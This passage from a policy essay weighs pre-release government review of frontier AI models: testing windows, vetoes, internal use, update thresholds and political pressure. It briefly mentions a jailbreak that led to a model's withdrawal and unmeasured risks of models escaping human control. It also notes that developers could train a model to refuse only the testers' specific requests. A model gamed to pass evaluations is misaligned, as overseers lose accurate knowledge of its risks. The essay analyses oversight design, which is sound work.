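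The best objection is that officials can already get most of this without a new law. The main developers voluntarily let CAISI test their models. In May, before Trump's order, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) endorsed a proposal for developers to share any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. Testing can also miss important problems. Officials helped test Fable 5, but Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak that led to its withdrawal.

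Sexton replies that developers can leave a voluntary system at any time. The companies with the most worrying results would have the most reason to do so. CAISI's testers can at least examine the product itself, while EPA usually had to judge a new chemical without test data.

How much officials learn will depend on the risk. Testers can give a model a piece of software and see whether it finds the flaws, but they have no agreed way to measure how likely a model is to escape human control, or how close AI is to improving itself without human help. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, that OpenAI's blueprint treats both as central risks but leaves CAISI to develop the measurements later. Until CAISI does, officials would learn little about either risk from a clean report.

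### Can the testers finish in time?

Suppose testing a model takes 45 days, the review window is 30 days, and the developer is ready to launch on day 30.

| Rule at the end of the window | Earliest launch | Share of testing complete at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Silence means permission | Day 30 | Two-thirds |
| The reviewer may take 15 more days, once | Day 45 | All |
| The developer needs approval | Day 45 | All |

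If the tests are equally likely to uncover a serious flaw on any day, a third of the flaws they find will be found after an automatic launch on day 30. If the delay costs the developer $2 million a day, the 15-day extension costs $30 million. That would be worth paying if the last 15 days of testing had more than a 3% chance of uncovering a flaw that would otherwise cause $1 billion in damage, which is the damage threshold in Anthropic's draft bill.

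Suppose a second developer submits a model on the same day, and one team tests the two models in turn. It starts on the second model on day 45 and finishes on day 90. If silence means permission, the second model can launch on day 30 without any testing. A 15-day extension does not help, because it runs out just as testing begins. If the developer needs approval, it has to wait until day 90. The team can test only about eight models a year, so it could not keep up with five developers that each submit two a year.

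Khan makes the same point about OpenAI's blueprint, which would control developers least when CAISI was busiest. She suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission, or funding that matches the number of models. The draft House bill that preceded the FRONTIER Act implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, roughly ten times the budget that the Associated Press reported in November. Running the tests is fairly cheap because it takes far less computing power than training a model. Hiring experts is harder because AI companies can pay them much more.

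New laws could also give the testers more to do. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the jobs the July version of the bill would assign to a single office, including licensing private auditors, reviewing incident reports, deciding which changes to a model count as substantial, and advising the Commerce Secretary on emergency orders.

The testers could save time by starting on an earlier version or doing the most important tests first. OpenAI would also let outside researchers examine a model before or alongside CAISI. But if the developer later changes the model or its safeguards, the testers will have to repeat some of the early tests.

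Developers might also agree to wait longer, as merging companies often do in return for an easier investigation and a better chance of avoiding a lawsuit. CAISI could offer neither, but OpenAI's blueprint would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognized safety evaluation. If an unfinished evaluation did not count, a developer with large government customers would have good reason to let CAISI finish.

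### Can anyone act on the findings?

A warning can be useful even if the developer changes nothing. If testers find that a model can break into a common type of software, the software's makers can use the remaining days before release to fix the flaw. Loesel sees this as one of the benefits of voluntary testing. A warning helps less with biological weapons because defenses such as stockpiles and disease surveillance take years to put in place, as Anthropic's framework notes.

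If the danger can only be reduced by changing or withholding the model, the government needs some way to influence the developer. OpenAI's blueprint relies on publicity before release and liability afterwards. Khan considers this workable for most of the framework but weakest for catastrophes. A lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack, and a developer can still release a model after a warning is published. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, says that CAISI should help prevent harm before it occurs, not just hold developers to account afterwards. Under OpenAI's plan, however, prevention would depend largely on developers following CAISI's advice.

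The government can still stop a model by means outside the review, as it did when it used export controls to shut down Fable 5. OpenAI's decision two weeks later to postpone a launch suggests that developers noticed. A compulsory review with no veto of its own would probably work much better alongside that power than without it.

Congress could weaken other legal means of stopping a model while creating a review. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that the company's draft would effectively leave the Commerce Department as the only agency able to stop a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the draft would arguably make it legally harder to block a dangerous release than it is now. A law that kept the waiting period and removed every other way to stop a model would be a pure case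 of review without a veto, but the older regimes provide almost no evidence about how developers would respond.

A backstop also has to work quickly. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. But they would examine each company and its models periodically, not necessarily before each launch, so the Department might be asking a judge to stop a model that the public was already using.

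### Would developers prepare earlier?

The 2001 merger exemption provides the best evidence that firms change their plans because they expect a review. But the firms that responded most were competitors that had reason to fear a lawsuit. An AI developer that expects only a critical report has less reason to change its plans.

AI developers also reach review later than merging companies do. Two companies can drop a merger before spending much on it, but a developer has usually paid for most of a model's training before anyone can test it, so it will rarely abandon the model at that point. If a review without a veto does affect developers, it is more likely to change their safeguards, their launch plans and the design of their next model.

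OpenAI's plan would make the findings public, unlike merger filings, so a developer could lose customers over a bad report. The Massachusetts hospital case suggests that such reports have limited effect by themselves, since Partners HealthCare gave up its purchase only when it faced a lawsuit.

But Partners rarely had a purchase of that size under review, while the leading AI developers would submit new models repeatedly. A company that ignored CAISI's advice in March might need its cooperation in September. Developers would also learn which tests to expect and could run them on their own models months ahead, in time to fix any problems.

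Such preparation makes models safer only if the tests measure the right things. A developer could train a model to refuse the particular requests that testers use but still answer similar ones. Khan also warns that developers may influence the tests themselves, because OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI work with them on its methods and rely partly on their measurements. Some cooperation is unavoidable because the companies have much of the expertise. To keep the tests independent, she recommends publishing the methods, having outsiders check them and leaving the final decisions to CAISI.

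Private evaluators create a similar problem if developers choose them. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may look for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

Of the four conditions, this one has the least support when nobody can stop a release, because the older regimes offer very little evidence that firms prepare for a reviewer who can only give advice. Most of the evidence from those regimes is about firms preparing for a reviewer who can cause them serious trouble.

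### Once the weights are public

A model's weights are the numbers it learned during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Publishing them is even harder to undo than a merger, so the case for acting beforehand is stronger.

The power to intervene later can therefore make up for a missing veto only if the developer keeps control of its model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. With an open model, a court order on day 31 might prevent further uploads but would not remove existing copies. Fines and lawsuits might still deter the developer from publishing, but only if it expected them.

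Reporting duties have the same weakness. Khan points out that a developer cannot observe how people use a model they have downloaded, so OpenAI's proposed incident reports would miss most incidents involving open models.

### Models in use before release

A chemical company generally cannot sell a product until the review is over, but an AI developer can use a model internally long before launch, for example to write code, run experiments or help train the next model. A review shortly before public release would come too late to prevent accidents during this internal use, such as the one OpenAI disclosed in July.

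In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate to require more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally." In its letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition complained that neither lawmakers nor the public could tell whether companies were following their own safety commitments.

The proposals treat internal use differently. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test a model before a company could use it internally. The July FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish how they make decisions about internal use, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The act's emergency order could also apply to a model still in development. Anthropic would issue a report every six months that includes any internal models substantially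 riskier than its public ones. OpenAI would have outside assessors periodically examine highly capable internal models.

The merger evidence may apply better to internal use of AI models than to public launches. Outsiders are even less likely to notice a model that never leaves a company's data center than to notice a small exempt merger, so a notice requirement would give officials information they are unlikely to get otherwise. As with mergers, though, notice would probably need a backstop to change what companies do.

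A rule that covers only public releases could also encourage companies to keep their strongest models to themselves for longer. They would lose the revenue from selling access but could still use the models in their own research.

### A product that keeps changing

A merger happens once, while developers may update the same model many times. If each update needed a 30-day review, a model updated monthly would always be under review. The developer might combine its changes into one large release, which would delay safeguard improvements that would help users immediately.

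OpenAI's blueprint calls for clear thresholds for when a new version must be evaluated again. The July FRONTIER Act would require a new public report after a "substantial" modification. Anthropic would require a new report when a model going into general release is materially more capable than any the developer has already deployed, or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model.

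A company could get around such rules with several small updates. Suppose the law requires a new review when a model scores at least 10% higher on a test of hacking skill than the previous version. Five updates that each raise the score by 8% would not trigger a review, but together they would raise it by 47%. An AI law could instead compare each update with the last version that officials reviewed, much as merger law adds up staged purchases.

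The encryption rules of 2000 are a useful precedent for minor changes because they let a company officer's certificate replace a second review. An AI developer could give a similar certificate for an update that only made a model faster or cheaper. But a change in training can have effects the developer did not intend, so the certificate would need some testing to support it.

### Deciding which models to review

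A merging firm can usually tell from the price whether it has to file, but a developer may not know whether a model is dangerous enough to require testing until it has run some tests. Many proposals therefore use simpler measures. Anthropic's framework, for example, covers developers that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

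Simple measures such as training compute are easy to apply but can miss dangerous models. Anthropic notes that developers may learn to train such models with less compute, which might make a capability-based threshold necessary. The government kept raising the speed threshold in its computer export rules, but it may need to lower the compute threshold for AI as training methods improve, and each reduction would bring more companies under the rules.

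A published computing threshold could also encourage developers to stop just below it, as Nvidia did with its chips. This would be harmless if the smaller model were less dangerous, but a developer might get similar abilities from better training data or a more efficient method. The threshold would then change how the developer built the model without making the model safer.

### A handful of companies

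The antitrust agencies received about 2,000 merger notices in fiscal year 2025, but AI reviewers would deal mostly with roughly five companies, by Khan's count. With so few companies, the government could reasonably examine every important model itself, so she questions why OpenAI wants to build an industry of private assessors. Government testers would not depend on developers for income and could use classified information more easily.

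A reviewer that deals with so few companies can get to know each one's methods and remember which of them followed its advice last time. This may give it some influence without a veto. But the companies will also get to know the reviewer, and may employ its staff before or after their time in government. Khan recommends rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period before people can move between the reviewer and the companies.

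The small number of companies also makes the effect of any review hard to measure. Wollmann could compare tens of thousands of mergers above and below a threshold, but with five developers, one company's change of leadership or an alarming accident could affect the figures more than the new law.

### The case against a veto

Officials who can block a model can also demand things that have little to do with safety. Loesel warns that a developer with revenue at stake will make concessions to get approval. One administration might ask for safeguards against cyberattacks, and another might ask the developer to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. The Fable 5 ban increased this concern because the government was already in a dispute with the company it acted against.

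Loesel cites the example of China, which in 2023 began requiring public AI services to register and undergo security assessments. Over time, officials began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's politics as well as its safety, and registration became a form of licensing.

The Chinese example is a good argument for limiting officials' discretion, but it also shows that leaving out a formal veto may not be enough to prevent one in practice. Loesel describes the original requirement as light. The SEC acquired an effective veto over new share issues in a similar way, and the White House had something close to one over AI models in the summer of 2026. Sexton describes a standing government veto as the status quo and argues that a formal process would be more predictable.

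The risk of political pressure therefore depends heavily on the kind of veto. Under the MONITOR Act, officials could keep a model off the market by doing nothing, which would give them the kind of power Loesel fears. Under Anthropic's proposed safeguards, an agency could act only for specific reasons, might have to persuade a judge, and would have to treat models with equivalent capabilities alike. These limits would make it harder for officials to apply political pressure, but they would be fully effective only if officials could not use export controls to get around them.

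Delay would be a drawback of a veto. Sexton notes that AI companies release new models every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. If a developer replaces its best model every six months, a 90-day wait takes up half the time before the next one arrives. Customers, including security teams that need the models to find and fix software flaws, would also have to wait for useful tools. The backlog of chemical reviews shows that review delays can become severe.

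A veto could also protect the largest companies from competition. They already have safety teams, lawyers and experience with government testers, while a smaller rival would face the full process for the first time just as it was catching up. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier, so this problem exists even without a veto. The revenue and spending thresholds would exempt most startups, but not a company that had just grown large enough to compete.

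A slow review could also keep older models in use, as some manufacturers say it does with chemicals. If a new AI model has better safeguards than the one it replaces, people will keep using the less safe model until the review ends. Reviewers could reduce this problem by comparing a new model with the ones already on the market.
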